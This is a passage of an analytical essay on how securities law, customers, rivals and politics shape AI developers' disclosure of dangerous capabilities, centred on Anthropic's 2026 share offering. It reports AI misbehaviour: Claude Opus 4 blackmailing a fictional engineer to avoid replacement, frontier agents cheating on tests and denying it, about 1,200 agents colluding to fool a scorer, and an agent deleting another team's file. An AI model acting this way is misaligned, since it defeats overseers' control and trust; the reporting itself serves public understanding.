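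Anthropic's notices about its own offering show how little a company says under these limits. In June, the company announced its confidential draft in a few sentences, under an SEC rule for such notices. In October, Anthropic (2026) added the stock exchange, the ticker symbol and where to get a prospectus. Neither notice described what the company's models could do.

A system card could be mistaken for publicity, since record hacking scores that alarm officials might also impress investors. SEC Rule 169 reduces this risk by letting a company keep releasing factual business information of a kind it has regularly released before, as long as the information is meant for people such as customers and not for investors. A test score published with each new model fits this fairly well, but a prediction that the next model will cross a threshold doesn't, because the rule excludes forecasts.

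These limits don't seem to have silenced Anthropic. In September, after it had submitted the confidential draft, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and its card on November 9, two weeks after the public filing and the day before the second amendment. Lawyers may have removed material from the card without outsiders knowing, but they did not stop or noticeably delay its release.

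Rule 169 favours whatever a company was already doing. A developer with a long record of detailed cards can keep publishing them, while one that has published little takes a small legal risk if it suddenly publishes a lot. A developer that wants to be more open would do better to start well before it hires a bank.

### Specific facts and long warnings

Axios counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But length alone is weak evidence of danger, because Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

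Companies have an incentive to write long risk disclosures, because an extra warning costs almost nothing and a missing one could lead to a lawsuit. The SEC has tried to counter this by requiring a short summary when the risk factors exceed 15 pages and by telling companies to put generic risks under a separate heading, but neither rule limits the total length. An investor who reads 93 pages may well miss the one sentence about a threshold that the company expects to cross.

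Test scores are risky to include in a registration statement because a precise figure can be wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to correct system cards after publishing them. A shareholder suing over an error in a card would have to prove that it was deliberate or reckless, but a material error in a registration statement can make the company liable even if it was honest. A careful lawyer would therefore leave the scores in the card and put a general conclusion in the registration statement. Investors can read both as long as the card is public.

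Securities law thus seems to lead companies to describe past events specifically and possible ones vaguely. Anthropic's filing is specific about the break-ins and the circumvented safeguards but vague about the danger to humanity, which is roughly the pattern that *Alphabet* and *Facebook* would encourage. However, this is only one filing, from a company that was already unusually willing to discuss such dangers, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed.

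Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. This is really a complaint about securities law, which requires companies to disclose what could make an investment lose value. Anthropic therefore ends many of its warnings with harm to its own business. Even when the filing discusses a disaster caused by another developer, it warns of possible "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and sweeping regulation.

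#### Lawsuits by shareholders

No shareholder appears to have sued a leading AI developer over what it said about dangerous capabilities. The nonprofits' suit of November 2026 relies on a consumer law and doesn't claim that investors lost money. The nearest precedents concern other products. Tesla shareholders sued over statements about the safety and abilities of its self-driving software. A federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in 2024, partly because some of the statements were forecasts. Tesla could use the safe harbour for forecasts, but Anthropic couldn't have used it for its prospectus.

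The SEC can also bring its own cases. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing publicly called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that when Boeing said this, it knew that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem and was redesigning the system. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. An AI developer that calls a model safe while its engineers are urgently repairing the safeguards would be in a similar position.

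The potential damages in a private suit are much larger. Under Section 11, they depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price. Suppose Anthropic had left out a material finding, the news pushed its shares from $83 to $73, and buyers still held all 1.127 billion shares from the offering. They could claim about $11.3 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause.

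Anthropic would owe nothing under Section 11 for the same omission unless its shares fell below $83. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the shares rose on the first day. Buyers have at most three years from the offering to sue. If Anthropic did leave something out, it would owe them money only if the finding came to light within that time and led investors to sell.

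## What a published danger tells customers and competitors

Investors have most reason to sell over a dangerous-capability finding if they expect it to drive customers away, but some findings attract customers. A security company that reads that a model can find unknown flaws in a browser may want to buy access. A bank that reads that a model blackmailed a fictional engineer may hesitate to let it handle email, because the result suggests the model might do harmful things nobody asked for. Finding browser flaws, by contrast, is an ability customers can use on request. A developer that cared only about sales would publish findings about its models' abilities and withhold findings about their bad behaviour.

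Some dangerous abilities have no legitimate market. No honest customer needs a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon, so reporting that a model can help with a step in making one advertises little except general skill in biology. Hacking ability does have a legitimate market, because defenders need the same skills as attackers.

### Marketing by fear

OpenAI was accused of advertising through fear in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several fluent paragraphs. It published a paper, sample outputs and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from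 reproducing the work. According to Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, many people thought the decision overcautious. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, but it needed investors. It set up a for-profit arm the next month, and Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment that July.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full one in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version released in August scored 6.72. The model could write credible text, but after August, holding back the full version gave the public very little extra protection.

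Nolan (2026) points out in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. On April 7, 2026, his own company, Anthropic, announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 40 organisations got access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners.

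Anthropic withheld the model but published a system card and striking examples of what it had done. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic reported that the model had found "thousands" of severe flaws in a month of tests. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it that responded over the network. Programmers had fixed that flaw, but about 99% of the others were still open, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic had not yet reported how many it had validated, so readers could check a few examples but not the total.

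Small (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’*, reported that critics called the warning a marketing ploy. The blogger rodtrent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, wrote that such announcements "hit like catnip for tech media". Small's article also shows how a warning grows as others repeat it. The headline attributes the phrase about weapons to Anthropic, but the article attributes it to Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher who does not work there.

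Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs gave Nolan a more practical explanation for the restricted release. He shared Anthropic's concerns but thought the company probably lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone. A company normally loses sales by holding back its best product, which makes its warning easier to believe. Anthropic gave up much less if it could not have served the model widely anyway. Paulo Shakarian, a professor at Syracuse University, called Glasswing responsible but also good for Anthropic's brand, since it "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world".

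Outside tests soon confirmed that the ability was real. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". But the improvement was uneven. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* noted that the model completed more than 85% of the institute's "Apprentice" tasks, but GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did about as well. Mythos Preview stood out in long sequences of actions, such as a simulated 32-step theft of data. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stressed that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself.

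A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These results are strong evidence that the warning was accurate, but they don't show whether it was also marketing, because an accurate claim sells a product at least as well as a false one.

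On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the general public. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed for its share offering. A sceptic could see the two months of restricted access as a long advertisement. Anthropic could answer that it needed the time to build safeguards, which it said in April it was working on.

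### The blackmail test

Marketing is a poor explanation for why Anthropic published the finding that brought Claude Opus 4 the most attention. In a test described in the model's May 2025 system card, Anthropic's testers had Claude act as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails suggesting that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

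Anthropic explained in the card that the testers had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it preferred to plead with the people in charge. This context was hard to fit in a headline. TechCrunch reported in its headline that the model turns to blackmail "when engineers try to take it offline", although both the engineer and the company were fictional. The article did explain the set-up, but many people see only the headline.

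Aengus Lynch, an Anthropic researcher, replied that other companies' models also resorted to blackmail, and in June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models to support this. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

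Some critics thought the scenario too contrived to predict how the model would behave in an office. Others worried that the card was too reassuring, because a model that hid its aims well might have produced the same results in Anthropic's other tests. Members of the team behind the card answered that they had not meant to reassure anyone, and that earlier models, including those of other developers, had comparable problems that nobody had warned users about. If they were right, Opus 4's reputation suffered because Anthropic had looked for and reported a fault that rival models shared.

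### Candid and silent developers

The reception of the blackmail test supports a common complaint that developers who disclose dangerous findings get worse publicity than those who stay silent. Journalists could quote the 84% blackmail rate that Anthropic published, but xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, so they had no results to quote from any tests xAI had run. Someone who compared the two companies only by their press coverage might conclude that Anthropic had the more dangerous model.

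One proposed remedy is for reviewers to criticise a missing card more harshly than a weak one. Suppose a developer discloses a mistake in training and argues that it did no harm. A reviewer who found the argument unconvincing would say so, but would also name a rival that has not said whether it made the same mistake, and call on that rival to answer.

This would take reviewers almost no effort, but it may be hard to keep up. A missing card gives a reviewer no details to discuss, so the complaint is much the same each time and soon stops being news. A developer could also avoid the harsher treatment by publishing a page of vague assurances. To prevent that, reviewers would have to count a card without results as missing, and then agree on how many results are enough.

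### Sales and share prices

Anthropic's candour brought it bad headlines but no obvious loss of sales. Its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August, three months after the blackmail story, and Nolan put it at $30 billion in April 2026. Revenue might have grown faster without the story, but any effect was too small to see in the total.

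These figures don't show that fear increases sales either. Nolan calculated that revenue had jumped 58% in March 2026 alone, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although a leak had revealed the model's existence that month. Glasswing is slightly better evidence of demand. Anthropic covered the first $100 million of the participants' costs, and early estimates suggested it might then charge about five times the price of Opus. It has since expanded the programme to three levels of access that security teams can apply for. But these customers presumably want the hacking ability, which Anthropic could have advertised without calling it dangerous.

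Price seems to worry business customers more than danger does. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies reconsidering their AI spending, and relayed a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

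Customers react to precautions, especially hidden ones. Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give worse help with some AI research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the system so that it refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and notifies the user in either case. Because the complaint was about a hidden safeguard, Anthropic probably lost more goodwill through secrecy than it would have through openness.

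Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its stance on safety could deter customers. It had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that, according to the filing, the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra contractual protections. This evidence concerns a refusal to allow certain uses, which affects customers more directly than a test result does.

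The S-1 also indicates how much Anthropic thinks it can slow down. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will limit the pace of development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

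This is consistent with a change Anthropic made in February 2026, when, according to The Next Web, it dropped a 2023 pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". For a company in this position, the main drawback of a dangerous-capability finding may be the months its safeguards take, during which a rival with no such finding can keep selling.

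Mowshowitz also offers reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose by 45% in three months. They include several unpopular models, complaints about how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, and competition from OpenAI's Astra. The complaints about data could stem from a safety measure, since a developer may need to keep data to detect misuse. But Mowshowitz doesn't list any dangerous-capability finding among the reasons, and OpenAI's Critical rating evidently didn't stop Astra from competing.

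Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 17% above the offering price, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows. The rise is weak evidence about how investors judged the more than 90 pages of risk factors. It is close to the long-run average for the first day of a US offering, and investors had been able to read the warnings for more than three weeks before Anthropic set the price.

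A visible failure can move a share price. In February 2023, Google's parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard included a wrong answer about a telescope. But that was a public mistake rather than a disclosed danger, and Microsoft launched a competing product the same week. Until Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, no leading American developer that sold little except AI had a public share price, so nobody could cleanly measure how investors react to a system card.

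### What rivals learn

The most useful thing a competitor can learn from a finding may be that an ability is within reach. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two computer-science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, which they had built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the model but described the method in its paper, and the results showed that the method was worth copying.

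Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from its training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A rival could infer that its own next coding model might have similar skills, even without a special collection of hacking material. A later article, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), explained that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. This ability concerned the Anthropic researchers more than the model's ability to find complex flaws. Defenders need to know this to prepare, but competitors also learn which skill to look for.

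Competitors can also use a finding to judge how far behind they are. OpenAI does not seem to have been far behind. Nolan reported three days after the Mythos announcement that OpenAI was already planning a similar restricted release of its own cybersecurity product. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both beat the faster trend.

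OpenAI must have begun most of that work before Anthropic's announcement, so the case gives little support to the fear, formalised in Ding's model, that a warning sets off a race. The announcement may still have affected how quickly OpenAI released its product. A smaller developer that had doubted that such skills were possible would have learned more from the warning than OpenAI did.

Commercial details can be informative too. A price five times that of Opus suggests that a model is expensive to run. A competitor that can charge less for the same ability then knows it could win customers.

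### Comparisons by outside testers

A developer loses much of its control over how findings are presented when someone else tests several companies' models at once. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on cheating by five leading models in cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Because the institute tested the models together, no company bore the bad publicity alone, whereas Anthropic largely had with the blackmail test.

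Victims of an incident can also publish before the developer does. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its platform five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved. It later emerged that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened.

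The security company Gray Swan made such comparisons routine on December 1, 2026, with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company writes the tests, keeps the questions private so they don't end up in training data, and says it publishes every result. It also offers journalists press kits and lets anyone reuse its charts, so a reporter can find a ranking without reading several long system cards.

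| Model | Attempts that broke chemical safeguards | Attempts that broke biological safeguards | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The cheating test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that publish the most about their own tests. Grok 4.7, from xAI, cheated in 50.9% of runs. In 2025, xAI avoided specific criticism of Grok 4 for weeks by publishing no card, but a developer can't avoid this comparison that way once its model is on sale.

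Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but the margin of error extends from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leaders means little. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A company that does badly on one test can advertise its result on another. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

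A business choosing an agent could use these results directly, so developers have a commercial reason to improve their models' behaviour whether or not they publish anything themselves. The tracker puts less pressure on them to publish dangerous-capability findings, because its chemical and biological benchmarks measure how often an attacker gets past a model's safeguards, not how much the model could then help. A developer can still score well on both if it omits the sentence about step X from its card.

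## Why a safety finding is read as a position on regulation

A customer who reads that a model helps novices with a dangerous task wants to know what the product will do, but people in politics are more likely to ask why the company published the finding. They often infer that the developer must think the government should regulate that capability, and therefore that it must want rules that would hurt its rivals. Someone who accepts both inferences can dismiss the finding as lobbying without checking whether it is true.

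### From a capability to a motive

The first step is weak because a finding describes a model, and regulation is only one of several possible responses. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it did not ask for a new law. Publicising a danger is also little evidence that a company wants something done about it, because the leading developers have promised in their safety frameworks to test for such dangers, and some laws now require them to report on severe risks.

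Developers that publish similar findings disagree about policy. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, while Anthropic ended up cautiously in favour. Elon Musk also supported the bill, although his company xAI published much less about its models than either company.

The first step is reasonable when the developer has said what it wants. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues that the law should require developers to have and disclose a framework for managing severe risks. A reader who knows this doesn't need to guess Anthropic's position on regulation from its test results.

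The second step is in effect an accusation of regulatory capture. The term usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator, but critics of AI companies use it for a company that promotes rules it can follow more easily than its competitors can. Anthropic's proposal partly fits this description. The company describes the required framework as similar to its own policy and to those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It also told California's AI working group that many of the group's draft recommendations matched what Anthropic already did. Such a law would require little change from Anthropic and more from a developer that publishes less. But it would not put OpenAI and Google at much of a disadvantage, because they could comply almost as easily.

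Small companies have more reason to worry, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. Paperwork that costs $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a developer with sales of $500 million, but only about 0.015% for a company that earns what Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. So whether a rule hurts start-ups depends heavily on whether it exempts them.

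Even if a rule favours its sponsor, that doesn't show why the sponsor wants it. A company that sincerely thought a precaution necessary would adopt it and then recommend it to others, so it would also ask for rules it already follows. A better test is whether the company supports rules that would restrict it before its rivals. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic was quietly promoting a bill to let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. That rule would probably restrict a leading developer before its weaker competitors. Lansing still takes the bill as a sign that Anthropic wants to keep control of how it is regulated, and the threshold is so high that most releases would never meet it.

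### David Sacks and Jack Clark

The best-known example of the full inference began with an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, on October 13, 2025. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, reports that Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he also argued that AI companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns. As part of his evidence, he cited a published finding, the signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card that the model was becoming more aware of its situation.

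David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, replied on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

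Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later Dario Amodei published a longer rebuttal, in which he aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had just supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but did not want to wait for Congress.

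This answers the part of the charge about start-ups well, but it is weaker against the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to burden larger rivals, because the exemption doesn't cover them. Sacks was right that Anthropic was lobbying for state regulation, but "principally responsible" is hard to defend. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills that year, and many were about topics such as deepfakes that have little to do with Clark's fears.

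Sacks's post also doesn't address whether Clark was right that Sonnet 4.5 showed more awareness of its situation. Anthropic's interest in that claim doesn't affect whether it is true, but it is a good reason to have someone outside Anthropic repeat the test.

### Political risk in Anthropic's S-1

A year later, Anthropic told investors that this kind of reaction was a business risk. It wrote in its registration statement that its policy work and public positions on safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to Stanciuc, the possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions.

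Most of these warnings concern what Anthropic's executives say and which policies they support, but one concerns disclosure itself. Lansing quotes Anthropic's statement that regulators "have and could continue to" use its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, or for stricter requirements than they apply to "less transparent competitors". Anthropic is saying that this has already happened, but it doesn't name any regulator or disclosure in the statement, so investors can't tell whether a dangerous-capability finding was involved.

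Anthropic tells investors that it expects to stay involved in politics, including through contributions and support for political organisations, and that its executives may keep speaking publicly about regulation. It also expects to keep advocating rules that could limit its products or "slow our growth relative to competitors". In particular, it wants industry-wide standards for using AI to speed up AI research, so that models' abilities don't advance faster than the work on making them safe.

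Companies add such warnings freely, so these passages don't show how likely Anthropic thinks a backlash is. The government's hostility has also varied. President Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" in February 2026, but Lansing notes that Trump had a private dinner with Amodei in September, where they reportedly discussed AI regulation.

#### The Pentagon dispute

Trump's remark in February came from the dispute over military uses of Claude, not from a published test result. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government then ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

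Testing played a part in the refusal. Amodei told the department that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But officials objected to the limits and to Anthropic's public defence of them, and the dispute did not start because of a system card.

The courts have disagreed about the government's motive. In August 2026 the Northern District of California held in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld a related exclusion under a different statute. It found in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. Anthropic asked the full court to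 rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it had not decided by November 20.

The only outside brief supporting the government in the case, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, reportedly cited Anthropic's own statements about catastrophic risk as evidence that its products were dangerous. The majority relied instead on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude and on the contract dispute. The case is therefore evidence that a public argument with the government can seriously harm a developer, but it is poor evidence that publishing a test result does.

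### Warning of danger and opposing a bill

A developer that reports a grave danger and supports regulation can expect the accusation Sacks made. If it reports the same danger but opposes a bill to regulate AI, or keeps building more powerful models, critics accuse it of inconsistency.

#### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and submit to audits, and it would have let California's attorney general sue them. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic said it would support the bill only with changes. It preferred holding companies responsible if a catastrophe happened to penalising them over their precautions before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it asked for. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that Anthropic wasn't certain.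 Lansing writes only that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, which fairly summarises the July letter but not the August one.

OpenAI opposed the amended bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that it would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle national security risks. Sam Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that he called for regulation in general but opposed it when an actual bill appeared. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

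The two companies differed again over SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI did not endorse it. It had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. OpenAI welcomed the law once it was in place, as a step towards aligning state and federal rules.

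A company can consistently believe that a danger is serious and that a particular bill is bad. The charge of inconsistency becomes more reasonable if the company never finds a bill it can support. Anthropic said what it wanted changed in SB 1047, moved towards support when it got much of that, and endorsed the next bill. Critics can answer, as Lansing does, that the next bill was far weaker. OpenAI's position was harder to test because it asked for action by Congress, which had passed no such law.

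#### Continuing to build

Anthropic also has to explain why it develops a technology it considers so dangerous. Its usual answer, which Lansing quotes, is that powerful AI is coming anyway and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. The company calls this "a calculated bet".

On June 4, 2026, three days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its share offering, its Anthropic Institute published "When AI Builds Itself". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the report disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much per day as in 2024. The institute recommended that the world keep open the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the proposal depended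 on agreement from developers around the world and a way to enforce it, and that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing".

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* calls the charge of hypocrisy wrong, because Anthropic had paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions that spring. According to the Northern District of California's ruling, Anthropic feared that the government's measures, if they stood in full, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for some principles, but the principle in that dispute was about how its models are used, not how fast it develops them.

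Anthropic's position on speed is conditional. Amodei returned to the subject in a September 2026 essay on pacing the frontier, and Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic won't pace itself alone. This position is coherent, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. But a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of Anthropic until everyone else agrees, so outsiders can't learn much from it about the company's sincerity. They may learn more from Anthropic's decision in February to drop its 2023 safety pledge, which had applied regardless of what its rivals did.

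This gives developers a political reason to say less about danger, though it doesn't affect whether Claude writes more than 80% of the new code. A company that has never called its models a grave threat can oppose every bill and build as fast as it likes, and nobody can quote its own findings to accuse it of hypocrisy.

### Effects on what developers publish

The most direct evidence that concern about such reactions changes what a developer publishes comes from reporting on OpenAI's economic research. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left, partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting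 as the company's advocacy arm.

OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesperson said the company had hired its first chief economist and expanded its economic research, and that the team's rigorous work covered disruption as well as benefits. In an internal memo after Cunningham left, Kwon wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it was releasing the technology, it should build solutions as well as publish research on problems.

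Wired's sources were anonymous, and no rejected paper has come out that would let outsiders judge why OpenAI held it back. Kwon's memo fits either account. A company can sincerely want to offer solutions alongside bad news, but if every worrying result has to wait for a solution, some will be published late or not at all.

The dispute was about jobs and growth, and it applies only partly to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's safety framework sets no threshold for unemployment, so the company could drop an economic study without breaking its framework or delaying a launch. Dropping the biology section of a system card would be much harder. OpenAI also published its provisional finding about Astra's cyber capabilities the day after reaching it, which is the opposite of what Wired's sources described. The comparison fits optional research better, because nothing obliges a developer to run an uplift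 trial or write a paper about what its results mean for society, and readers would not notice that such work was missing.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, resigned in October 2024. He explained that the company was now so prominent, and people examined its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. He thought some restrictions were reasonable for a company but that these had become too much for him. His explanation concerned optional publications, and he didn't say that OpenAI had hidden a dangerous capability.

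A year earlier, the New York Times reported that Altman had reprimanded Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, over an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. He considered the paper dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The worry about regulators is explicit here, but Toner was an outside researcher and her paper was already public, so the episode is evidence of pressure rather than withholding.

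In Anthropic's lawsuit, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. They were supporting Anthropic, and they did not identify any finding that anyone had withheld. Anthropic has kept publishing long system cards since the government moved against it. Political fear may have changed those cards, but not in ways that outsiders can see.

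### Separating findings from advocacy

A fixed reporting template can make a finding look less like a political statement. If a developer runs the same tests on every model and reports the scores in the same order, an alarming score needs no explanation other than that it was the result. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards partly work this way, although both companies change their tests as models become too capable for the old ones.

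A template doesn't control what executives do with the results. Clark cited a test result from the Sonnet 4.5 card in an essay arguing about policy, and Sacks responded to the argument. "When AI Builds Itself" included both figures about Anthropic's code and a recommendation about pausing. Anthropic could have published the figures by themselves first. Critics might still have suspected its motives, but they could have accepted the figures without seeming to endorse a pause.

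Developers can also bring in outside authors. OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT had a Harvard economist as a co-author and came out as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a respected academic body. Cunningham, another co-author, left OpenAI the same month. An outside economist can vouch for the method of a study that a company agrees to publish, but has no power over studies it decides not to publish. Evaluators who work inside a developer and have the right to publish their findings would be a stronger check. Anthropic plans to let evaluators work inside the company, and how much this helps will depend on whether they can publish without its approval.

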